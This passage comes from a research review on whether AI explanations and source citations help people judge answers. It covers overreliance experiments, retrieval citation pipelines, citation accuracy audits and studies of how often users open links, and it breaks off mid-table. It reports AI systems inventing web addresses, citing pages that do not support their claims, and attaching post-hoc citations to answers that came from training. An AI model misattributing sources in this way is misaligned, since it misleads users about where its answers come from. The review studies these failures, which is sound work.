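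Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, report that written explanations raised confidence without improving accuracy, but two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, made all 2,730 judgements. The same models had written the explanations, which accompanied forecasts of a household's electricity use. In one test, the models estimated how far off each forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the data alone and 39.2% with an explanation added, a difference that was not significant. The paper treats the models as stand-ins for non-expert readers, but it doesn't test whether such readers would respond the same way.

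### Signs of competence and the cost of checking

These failures are usually attributed to two causes. The first is that people tend to mistake a polished answer for a reliable one, as described earlier, and Kim and colleagues cite evidence that people may trust a system more simply because it gives an explanation. The second is that checking an explanation takes effort, which people often don't make.

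A simple calculation shows how the two parts work against each other. Suppose an answer has a probability *e* of being wrong, a check would correct an error with probability *d*, and avoiding an error is worth *v*. Ignoring the risk of wrongly rejecting a correct answer, checking pays if its cost *c* is low enough:

*e* × *d* × *v* > *c*

Suppose the AI is wrong 26% of the time, a check corrects half of its errors, and each uncorrected error would take up ten minutes of the user's time later. A check then saves an average of 0.26 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.3 minutes. If checking takes five minutes, the user saves time by accepting the answer unchecked. An explanation that cuts checking to one minute makes it worthwhile. But if the same explanation makes the AI seem so competent that the user thinks it is wrong only 10% of the time, they will expect a check to save only half a minute and won't bother.

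In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether the effort of checking an AI's answer affects overreliance. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation was easy to check. For example, people can follow a route drawn on a large maze much faster than they can find one. Higher pay for right answers also reduced overreliance, which suggests that people were partly choosing how much effort to make.

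The experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, mainly documents the problem, although it is sometimes read as support for the same idea. As Lukassen and colleagues summarise it, explanations led people to accept more wrong recommendations and didn't improve the joint performance of person and AI. One possible interpretation is that a written reason for the recommended option does little to reduce the work of checking, because the reader still has to consider whether another option is better.

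An explanation is also easy to check only if it and the question together contain what the reader needs. This is true of a maze, and it was true of the contradictory answer about Brazil. If the model had instead put the continent's population at 300 million, its figures would have supported the wrong answer, and the reader would have needed an outside source or some knowledge of the subject to notice the mistake. The predictions about students pose a different problem, because a plausible reason why a student should pass can't establish that the student did.

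The gain on the LSAT questions fits this account reasonably well, since a reader can check a logical argument using only the question. The visual puzzles were self-contained too, but the model explained them in words, and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* suggests that translating those words back into shapes may take effort. The experts' explanations fit the account less well, because they were also written arguments about LSAT questions but produced a much smaller gain than the model's. The two sets of explanations may have differed in clarity, and the experiment didn't measure how hard either was to check.

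### Making people answer first

If people accept answers because checking takes effort, an interface can require some of that effort before it shows the answer. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. In one, participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to ask for it.

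These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing only the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would probably drop the most effective version. The benefit was also larger, on average, for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so the people most inclined to accept answers without thinking might gain least.

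Giving a first answer can also make people resist good advice because, as Schoeffer and colleagues warned, they may cling to an answer once they have given it. The staged puzzle experiment always required a first answer. When the AI disagreed with them, participants who had felt least confident adopted its answer in 81.8% of cases, compared with 35.9% for those who had felt most confident. This difference is useful if people are confident mainly when they are right, but otherwise misplaced confidence leads them to reject correct answers.

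The method is better suited to questions that people can try to answer themselves. A doctor can write down a diagnosis before looking at the AI's suggestion. But someone who asks a chatbot when a grant closes usually has no date in mind, so making them guess would take time without giving them anything useful to compare the answer with.

### Giving the case for both sides

A contrastive explanation gives reasons for choosing one answer over another. In its simplest form, the model writes an argument for each option, and the user compares them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tested this on fact-checking. When people read only the model's explanation of its verdict, they relied too much on it if it was wrong. Showing them a case for and against each claim reduced this overreliance.

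But it didn't make people significantly more accurate than giving them search results did. The experiment was small, with 16 people per group, as Kim and colleagues note, and the model is now old. Showing people two fluent arguments also hides which answer the model favours, which is useful to know when the model is usually right. Readers then have to judge the arguments themselves, and may know too little about the subject to do so.

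A contrastive explanation can instead address the mistake a person is likely to make. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI that explained how its choice differed from the one it predicted the person would make. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved people's later decisions without AI, compared with ordinary explanations, and did not make their decisions less accurate while they used the AI. The benefit was in learning the task, which is different from spotting the AI's errors.

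An explanation doesn't protect users from wrong answers just by being contrastive. One of the styles Fan and colleagues used to defend wrong answers was counterfactual reasoning, which describes what would have led the model to a different answer. They suggest using contrastive explanations when a user seems to trust an answer too much, but they didn't test this.

### Telling people about a model's limits

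A developer can also warn users about a system's weaknesses before they use it. This takes little effort from users, but the evidence for it is weak. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 2026) tested such a warning with 418 people in the UK. The system was an image classifier for skin cancer, not a language model. Participants rated 15 predictions, each shown with a cancer score, a reliability score and a map of the image areas that influenced the result.

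One group learned beforehand that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the prediction, even though the mark on the skin was the same. Other groups saw examples of confident predictions, uncertain ones or both, and one group saw no examples. The researchers then compared people's trust with six measures of the system's performance, such as its accuracy on the cases they had seen. After controlling for factors such as people's general tendency to trust AI, they found a significant difference between the first group and the group without examples on three of the six measures. They did not find this difference on a questionnaire about overall trust in the system.

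The particular cases that people saw explained more of the variation in their trust than anything they had read beforehand. Their trust didn't become better matched to the system's performance over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising because nobody told them which predictions were right. Ratings of trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy were strongly correlated (0.87 to 0.93), so it is hard to say exactly what the warning changed. Ventura and colleagues didn't measure whether people would have followed the predictions.

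Giving people feedback after each case may not be enough to make explanations helpful. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people learned after every decision whether they had been right, but neutral explanations still made them follow the AI more often without making them more accurate.

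## How are answers tied to sources, and do the sources support them?

An explanation comes from the same model as the answer, so it can repeat the same mistake. A link to the agency's notice lets the user compare the answer with something the model didn't write. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about such a link: whether the source exists, whether it supports the particular claim, and whether it is good enough for what the user plans to do. Users can often answer only the first question from a visible citation, and sometimes they can't answer any of them.

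### From question to cited answer

Chatbots that cite sources commonly use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. The process has five steps, and each can introduce an error:

1. The system turns the user's message into a search query. If the query leaves out the year, the search may return an old notice.
2. It retrieves passages from documents that it has already divided into short pieces. It looks for shared words, or for similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning. A passage can contain the date but not the heading that names the grant round.
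3. It ranks the passages and keeps the best few. Last year's notice may rank higher because its wording is closer to the question.
4. The model writes an answer from the question and the passages. It may mix up two grant rounds, or ignore the passages and answer from what it learned in training.
5. It adds citations, and may attach the right date to the wrong page.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) used a system of this kind to answer questions using Wikipedia articles. They divided the articles into 100-token passages and retrieved 30 per question by matching words. Another model reordered these, and the top five went to Command R+, which Cohere had trained for such tasks. Command R+ predicted which passages were relevant and which it should cite, wrote an answer without citations, and then wrote one with citations.

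Errors add up over the five steps. If each step independently succeeded 95% of the time, only 77% of answers would have no errors.

Alternatively, the model can write its answer first, and software then looks for pages that support each statement. This works with any model, and the software can correct or remove statements for which it finds no support. But searching for a statement such as "applications close on Friday" favours pages that agree with it, including outdated ones such as last year's notice. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of the two approaches by Saxena and colleagues, which found a consistent trade-off between how much of an answer has citations and how often those citations are correct.

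### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures that researchers still use. Citation recall is the share of statements that have full support from their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Suppose an assistant describes a grant in five statements with six citations:

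| Statement | Citations that support it | Citations that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Applications close on Friday. | notice | |
| The maximum award is €10,000. | notice | news report |
| Charities may apply. | guide | |
| The agency replies within six weeks. | guide | |
| Most applicants succeed. | | news report |

Four of the five statements have full support, so recall is 4 ÷ 5 = 80%. Four of the six citations support their statement, so precision is 4 ÷ 6 = 67%. An assistant that cited all the pages it found after every statement would tend to have high recall but very low precision. Removing the claim about success rates, along with its citation, would raise recall to 100% and precision to 80%.

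Some statements need more than one page to support them. If the assistant writes that the grant covers travel and equipment, one cited page may confirm the travel and another the equipment. Liu and colleagues count both citations as correct because together they support the whole statement. If a third cited page supported the whole statement by itself, the two partial citations would count against precision.

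Neither measure covers what an answer leaves out. The assistant could cite every statement perfectly and still omit that the agency had extended the deadline. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface for researchers that breaks both the answer and the source papers into single claims and matches them. It shows the user which claims in the answer lack support and which claims in the papers are missing from the answer.

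### Checking support automatically

Checking tens of thousands of citations by hand is slow, so researchers often automate the check by testing for textual entailment. One text entails another if someone who accepts the first would conclude that the second is true. A classifier takes the cited passage and the statement as input and predicts whether the passage entails the statement. Newer audits use a general language model with written instructions for the same task.

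The checker can assess only the text it is given, which may be just the beginning of a long page. "It closes on Friday" is hard to check without knowing what "it" refers to, and a single sentence may contain both a supported claim and an unsupported one. A citation marker after two sentences may apply to both or only to the second.

Even with clear inputs, checkers make mistakes. Onweller and colleagues cite AttributionBench, a test on which a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored only about 80%. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time on whether a source supported a medical statement.

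An error rate of that size can distort an audit. Suppose a checker misjudges 12% of supported statements and 12% of unsupported ones. It would give a system with a true support rate of 90% a score of 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 12% ≈ 80%, but a system with a true rate of 50% would still score 50%. The measured gap between the two systems would be about 30 points instead of 40.

### Links that lead nowhere

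The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools in February 2025 and published the results in CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave every tool an extract from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for each extract returned the original article among the first three results.

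The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 extracts, and 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company didn't guarantee accurate citation. ChatGPT identified only one of ten extracts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner had a partnership with OpenAI.

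Most people don't use these tools to identify an article from an extract, and some of the publishers had blocked the tools' web crawlers. The test measures how often the tools invented or confused sources when they failed to find the right one, but not how often their ordinary citations support what they write.

Broken links also turn up in ordinary research answers. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses that ten systems cited in answers to 100 research questions. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses didn't load. The researchers classed one of these as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no saved copy. By this test, 3% to 13% of all addresses were invented. The archive is incomplete, so some of those pages may have existed.

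Deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, apparently invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary web search. But there were only two such agents, and Google's supplied nearly three-quarters of their addresses. Its rate was 13.3%, while OpenAI's was 3.5%. Most of the addresses that failed for OpenAI's agent had once led to real pages.

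These ten systems are now old. Rao and colleagues tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, along with Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the ten, on a larger set of questions from 32 fields. They found that 9.4% of the web addresses Claude gave didn't load, compared with 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini. Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine.

Broken links are fairly easy to fix, because software can test them without understanding the text. Rao and colleagues gave the same three models a link checker and let them replace bad addresses. The share of addresses that didn't load fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The checker couldn't classify 10% to 20% of addresses, often because a site blocked automated visits, but most of those sampled were working pages. The smaller GPT-5-nano benefited less. It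 called the checker but kept proposing addresses the checker had already flagged.

### Working links and unsupported claims

A working link may lead to a page that doesn't contain the claim. In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, and 34 people judged the citations. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

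| System (2023) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% |

The systems whose answers people rated as more helpful had less accurate citations. This could be a coincidence, since Liu and colleagues evaluated only four systems, but they offer a plausible reason. Bing Chat often copied sentences from the pages it cited, which made its citations accurate even when the sentences had little to do with the question.

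Medical answers had similar problems. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used SourceCheckup, an automated method that splits answers into statements and compares each one with the cited sources. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Doctors' assessments backed up the automated results.

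Journalists reached a similar conclusion about answers to news questions. In a 2025 study led by the BBC and coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union, staff from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers. Overall, 45% had at least one significant problem with sourcing, accuracy or something else.

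The 2026 audit by Onweller and colleagues covers more recent models. They gave 14 models web search and had them write cited reports on 130 research questions. Software extracted every claim-citation pair, fetched the cited page and tested whether the link worked. A language model then judged whether the page was about the same topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows six of the models.

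| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The citations nearly always lead to a real page on the right subject, but for several of these models the page fails to support the claim about half the time. A reader who only glances at the page could easily miss this because it is on topic.

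The way the software assigns citations probably makes the last column look worse. If a passage ends with a citation, the software applies it to every earlier uncited sentence in the passage. Some of those sentences may be the model's own introduction or conclusion, which the cited page was never meant to support. The judge also marked uncertain cases as unsupported. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. They didn't run the same test on reports written by people, so it is hard to say how far these models fall below a careful human writer.

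For the same reasons, their percentages can't be compared directly with those from 2023, so the figures don't show that citation has got worse since then. Liu and colleagues used human judges and questions that were easier on the whole, and they considered only the citations inside each sentence.

Pages supported a smaller share of the models' claims when the models searched more. When GPT-5.4 could make only two calls to its tools, such as web searches, pages supported 78.6% of its claims, but with 150 calls they supported 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Links worked and pages stayed relevant at every level. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model that has read too many pages confuses facts from different ones. Their experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that reports based on more searches contain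 more uncited sentences of summary, which the software would count as unsupported. Some of the percentages may also be based on very few claims, since 11 supported claims out of 14 would give 78.6%.

All of these figures can vary from one run to the next. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) points out that the same query can produce a different set of sources each time, and that research on citation accuracy has mostly ignored this. A small difference between two systems in a single run may therefore be due to chance.

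### Whether the model used the source

A cited page can support a statement without having influenced it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model received the page, the page supports the statement, and the page causally influenced the statement. If a model has learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and then looks for a retrieved page that mentions Berlin, the citation may be correct but it isn't faithful. They call this post-rationalization. Citations that software adds after the answer is finished are necessarily unfaithful, because the model did not receive those pages while writing.

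To test for post-rationalization, the researchers took short phrases that Command R+ had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to the end of other documents. A phrase alone is not evidence, so a model that uses its sources properly shouldn't cite it. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, and in 57% when it was one the model had previously judged relevant but not cited.

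Wallat and colleagues say that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, which overstates their result. The 57% is the share of planted documents that the model cited, not the share of its ordinary citations that were unfaithful. The documents behind that figure were also about the right subject, so other features may have led the model to cite them. Still, the experiment shows that a few matching words can be enough to make a model cite a document.

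van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and ran each one twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated document. The model was supposed to add a citation only in the first case. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a method called activation patching, and measured how far the model's tendency to start a citation changed:

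score = (patched − unrelated) ÷ (relevant − unrelated)

Each term is the model's preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop. A score of 0 means the copied value made no difference, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the citation.

An early part of the model processed the country name "Uganda" in the document and passed the result to the same word in the question. Changing the internal values at that word in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The values at the position where the model produced the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. van Dort and Heuss conclude that whether the model cites a source may depend on a shortcut that matches names between the document and the question, and that this shortcut runs alongside the process that produces the answer.

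They could also control whether the model cited documents. Strengthening the parts of the model that promote citation restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening the parts that citation depends on removed nine of 13 unwanted ones. But the same parts controlled citation whether or not it was deserved, and across the full set of questions, strengthening them also made the model cite unrelated documents slightly more often.

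This evidence comes from one small model from 2024, and it doesn't show that the model ignored the document when it answered. van Dort and Heuss traced the parts of the model that produce citations but not the parts that produce the answer, so the two may overlap. The unrelated documents were about other subjects, so a matching name was a good sign of relevance. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would have been a harder test of the shortcut.

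As with explanations, a user can check a citation even if it isn't faithful. Faithfulness matters more when sources change. Suppose the agency moves its deadline to Monday and updates the notice. A system that reads the date from the notice will answer "Monday". If the model learned the old date in training and only attaches the notice as a citation, it will answer "Friday" and link to a page that looks up to date. Developers can test for this by changing the date in a retrieved document and checking whether the answer changes.

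### Supported by a false source

A fully supported claim is still false if its source is wrong. In the grant example, recall would stay at 80% and precision at 67% even if the agency had put the wrong date in its notice. Liu and colleagues note that their audit measured whether readers could verify a statement, not whether it was true. An audit will also count a true statement as a failure if it lacks support.

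The quality of the sources therefore needs its own check. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and ran the cited pages through a tool that detects AI-written text. All four engines cited pages the tool classified as AI-generated. Such tools make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate. But if nobody checked the page, the citation only supports one model's claim with another's. More links don't necessarily help, because five websites may have copied the same wrong date from one press release.

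### Tracing an answer to the training data

A model that answers without searching has no retrieved page to cite, only its training data, which may contain trillions of tokens. The two main ways to look for the documents behind an answer are to estimate which ones affected it and to search for ones that contain the same words.

Influence functions estimate how an answer would change if a particular document had counted for slightly more or less in training. Retraining the model without each document would answer the question directly but would cost far too much, so the method uses calculus instead. Let *θ* be the trained model's parameters, *L*(*z*, *θ*) its error on a training document *z*, and *f*(*θ*) the thing to explain, such as the log-probability of answering "Friday". Then

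influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

The term ∇*L* shows which changes to the parameters would increase the error on the document, and ∇*f* shows which changes would make "Friday" more likely. *H* contains the second derivatives of the average training error, which describe how sharply that error rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. A positive influence means that giving the document more weight would make "Friday" more likely. Removing one of *n* documents changes *f* by roughly −1/*n* times its influence.

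For example, suppose a simple model predicts how many days an application takes by averaging ten past cases, one of which took 14 days, and the average is 5 days. If *L* is half the squared error, *H* is 1 and the influence of the 14-day case on the prediction is 14 − 5 = 9. For removing that case, the formula gives an estimated change of −9 ÷ 10 = −0.9 days, which would bring the average to 4.1 days. The actual average without it is (50 − 14) ÷ 9 = 4.0 days, so the estimate is close but not exact.

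For a language model, *H* would have a row and a column for each of billions of parameters, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible error, which is not true of large models. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic applied an approximate version to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential passages were often related to the output by theme rather than wording.

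A high influence score is evidence that a document affected the answer, but not that the document supports it. For example, a notice with a Monday deadline could make the answer "Friday" more likely just by training the model to end such sentences with a weekday. Influence is also usually spread over many documents, so even the highest-scoring one may account for very little of the answer.

Text matching is simpler and much faster. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace for its OLMo models. The tool looks for stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the long and unusual ones, and shows the user the documents that contain them. It does this within seconds by using an index of the training data prepared in advance.

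A match proves that the words were in the training data, which can be enough to show that a model has reproduced someone's text. But the model may not have got them from the matching document, since a phrase like "applications close on Friday" may appear in thousands of others. The search also misses documents that state the same fact in different words, and it requires access to the full training data, which the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude don't publish.

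## Do people check the sources they are given?

A citation that doesn't support its claim does little harm if the reader opens the page and notices, but in ordinary use people seldom click the links in AI answers. The links can still make those answers seem more reliable. People look at evidence far more often when it is in the same window as the answer, though it is less clear that they then make better decisions.

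### Clicks on the links in AI summaries

The most direct evidence on whether people click on sources comes from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above many search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used data from 900 American adults who let an app record their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% produced an AI summary. Nearly nine in ten summaries cited at least three sources.

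| What people did next | Summary shown | No summary |
|---|---|---|
| clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

In the remaining visits, people searched Google again or went to some other site.

The 1% is approximate. Pew recorded only the first three sources in each summary and reran the searches in April to see what the pages contained, so it missed clicks on later sources and on links that had changed by then. If a page appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew counted a click on it as a click on the summary. But the true figure would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that people rarely click the sources.

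The difference between 8% and 15% is weaker evidence, because the two groups of searches weren't alike. Google showed a summary for 60% of searches that began with a word such as "who" or "why", but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website, while someone who asks why the sky is blue may only want an answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) warns that these data don't show what the summaries caused. Its percentages match Pew's and it appears to use the same data, so it doesn't count as a second measurement.

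A low click rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since someone who looks up an actor's age may not mind a wrong answer. Clicking rarely could be sensible if people clicked mainly when a summary was doubtful and an error would matter, but the browsing records can't show whether they did. Surveys suggest that many people don't check AI output, even at work. Ryser and colleagues cite one in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and another in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI-generated content.

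### What people say next in a conversation

Chatbot users can also question an answer by replying to it. Biswas and Lin studied 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The pairs come from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations, and WildChat, whose users agreed to let researchers record their chats with ChatGPT.

This study found that 31.9% of answers invoked an outside authority and 1.33% included a written-out web address, a ratio of about 24 to 1. The first figure is probably too high, because it comes from software that looks for certain phrases, and a small manual check found that only about two-thirds of its hits were correct. Correcting for this still leaves a ratio of about 16 to 1.

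A language model sorted the users' replies into three classes. Suppose the assistant has said that applications close on Friday:

- In a checking reply, the user asks for evidence or confirmation, for example "Where does it say that?"
- In a challenging reply, the user disputes the answer or offers another, for example "The notice says Monday."
- In an accepting reply, the user carries on without visibly questioning the answer.

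Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation and received a relevant reply, according to a model that classified the replies. One person reviewed 200 replies the model had labeled as checking and 200 it had labeled as challenging, and agreed with 89% and 92% of those labels, respectively. Nobody measured how many checking or challenging replies the model missed.

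Biswas and Lin then compared users' replies to answers with and without certain features, controlling for topic, length, the system used and other factors. They report relative risk ratios. If ten users normally check an answer for every 70 who accept it, a ratio of 1.10 means that 11 check an answer with the feature for every 70 who accept it.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
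| written-out web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| suggestion to verify the answer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| expression of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |

The figures for web addresses come from a coarser model, because so few answers contained one.

Links are associated with more scepticism from users, but this may be because users who already doubt the assistant ask for a source, get a link, and go on arguing. The rest of the data partly supports this explanation. Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned over 70% of answers. Users who had just questioned an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one, but most of that difference disappeared when the researchers compared exchanges within the same conversation. The features of an answer predicted the user's reply only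 slightly better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.55. The topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation predicted it a little better, at 0.59.

The kind of task also affected how people responded to uncertain answers. In conversations about technical problems, users were slightly more likely to check an uncertain answer than a confident one, but less likely to dispute it. Someone repairing a computer can often respond to "it might be the driver" by asking how to find out.

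The records don't include clicks or browsing outside the chat, so 28.7% isn't the share of answers that people verified. A user who opens the agency's notice and sees that the Friday deadline is correct counts as accepting the answer, just like one who never looked. A user who opens it and finds that the deadline is Monday may count as challenging the answer. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although they are only asking the same system that may have made the mistake.

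### Trust in citations that nobody opens

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect trust. In March 2024, 303 people each asked ten questions of their own on a website and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the website cut them to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number in brackets, and people had to move the mouse over it to see the web address. The addresses were the top search results for the answer for some participants, and pages the software had found for somebody else's questions for others.

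People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations didn't raise trust more than one did. They rated answers with random citations lower than answers with relevant ones. The two kinds looked identical until someone moved the mouse over a citation number, so the difference presumably came from the people who looked, perhaps partly because they then trusted later answers less. Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 looked at one at least once, but they did so for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%).

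People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. They may have checked because they already had doubts, or seeing the address may have raised those doubts; the experiment doesn't show which. When someone had checked a random citation, average trust in the answer was 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers with no citation. An irrelevant citation seems to lose its effect once someone looks at it, though this comparison rests on only part of the 193 checks. According to the abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the main text directly compares only the random citations that people had checked, so I consider the broader claim plausible but not established.

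Ding and colleagues measured trust but didn't mark the answers right or wrong, so their results can't show whether the extra trust was deserved or led to worse decisions. The "checks" in their study were only glances at a web address, which can reveal that a website is irrelevant but not whether a relevant one supports the claim.

In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser. The students knew that AI systems make things up, and many said they would check anything important. But a citation usually reassured them, especially if the answer seemed plausible. One student said they "would not go the extra step" of looking at the cited website because they already had the information they needed.

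Another student asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. Copilot cited a page with an address ending in ".org.uk", which the student took as a sign of quality because it seemed to be linked to the National Health Service. When the interviewer asked what the website was about, the student discovered that its subject was how to talk to someone in distress, not thyme. The student still thought Copilot's list of drawbacks was logical, but began to wonder whether it was true.

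The participants were a small group of students from one university, and students may trust citations more than other people because they are used to seeing them in academic papers. Several also planned to check Copilot's answers with a search engine, although Copilot had already based its answers on a web search. For example, if the top result is last year's notice, a student may find the same wrong date twice and take it as confirmation.

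### Evidence in the same window

If people skip sources because opening them takes effort, a developer can put the evidence next to the answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people and eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave a certainty figure. It got half of the claims wrong. Participants could click to reveal two documents that the AI had based its judgement on, then chose whether to use the judgement or do more research.

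Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. By comparison, the paper reports that participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment with the invented system Theta clicked on sources 22% to 28% of the time. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, however, people who saw no uncertainty information opened an external link on 56% of questions.

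The convenient layout probably helped, but so did the task. Participants were told to act as fact-checkers, had up to five minutes per claim and little else to do, and were given documents already selected for them. Someone who asks a chatbot a quick question on the bus has none of these advantages.

Some participants also saw an explanation, which either gave reasons for the verdict or described why the AI was more or less certain.

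| Explanation | Opened all evidence | Used right judgements | Used wrong judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83% | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| reasons for the verdict | 57% | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| reasons for the certainty | 55% | 71.4% | 32.1% |

Explanations clearly reduced how much evidence people opened, but they made no significant difference to trust in the AI or to how often people used its judgements, whether those were right or wrong. An explanation that quotes the documents may save people from reading all of them. But selective quotation could hide a problem, and this would be harder to notice in longer documents.

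People in all three groups used right judgements about twice as often as wrong ones, which makes them more selective than people in most of the experiments described so far. The documents they were given as evidence may explain this. The group without explanations offers some support, since its members had little else to go on except the certainty figure and what they already knew. The certainty figure was no help, because high and low figures were equally common for right and wrong judgements, and people said they had used their own knowledge in only about a quarter of decisions. But there was no comparison group without the documents, so nobody can say how much of the selectivity they produced, or how much came from wrong judgements that simply looked odd.

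People who do more research may also still get the answer wrong. If people behaved this way with an AI that was right 74% of the time, they would accept about 54 right judgements and 9 wrong ones in every hundred, and research the other 37. They would need to get more than half of those 37 right to beat someone who accepted everything. They might do so easily with enough time, but the experiment ended before they did the research.

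The researchers had removed the names of the sources so that participants' opinions of particular publishers wouldn't affect the results, and many participants complained. Some tried to guess how reliable a document was from its format or the statistics in it, and a few treated numbers as a sign of a respectable source. Making a document easy to read therefore solves only part of the problem, because a reader who finds that it supports the claim still needs to know who wrote it.

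### Claims beside their evidence

PaperTrail, the interface that matches individual claims in an answer with claims in research papers, makes checking more precise. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested it with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two AI-written texts about studies of Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with a version that showed the source passage when they clicked on a highlighted sentence. They were advised to spend about 20 minutes on each text.

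| Measure | Source passages | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
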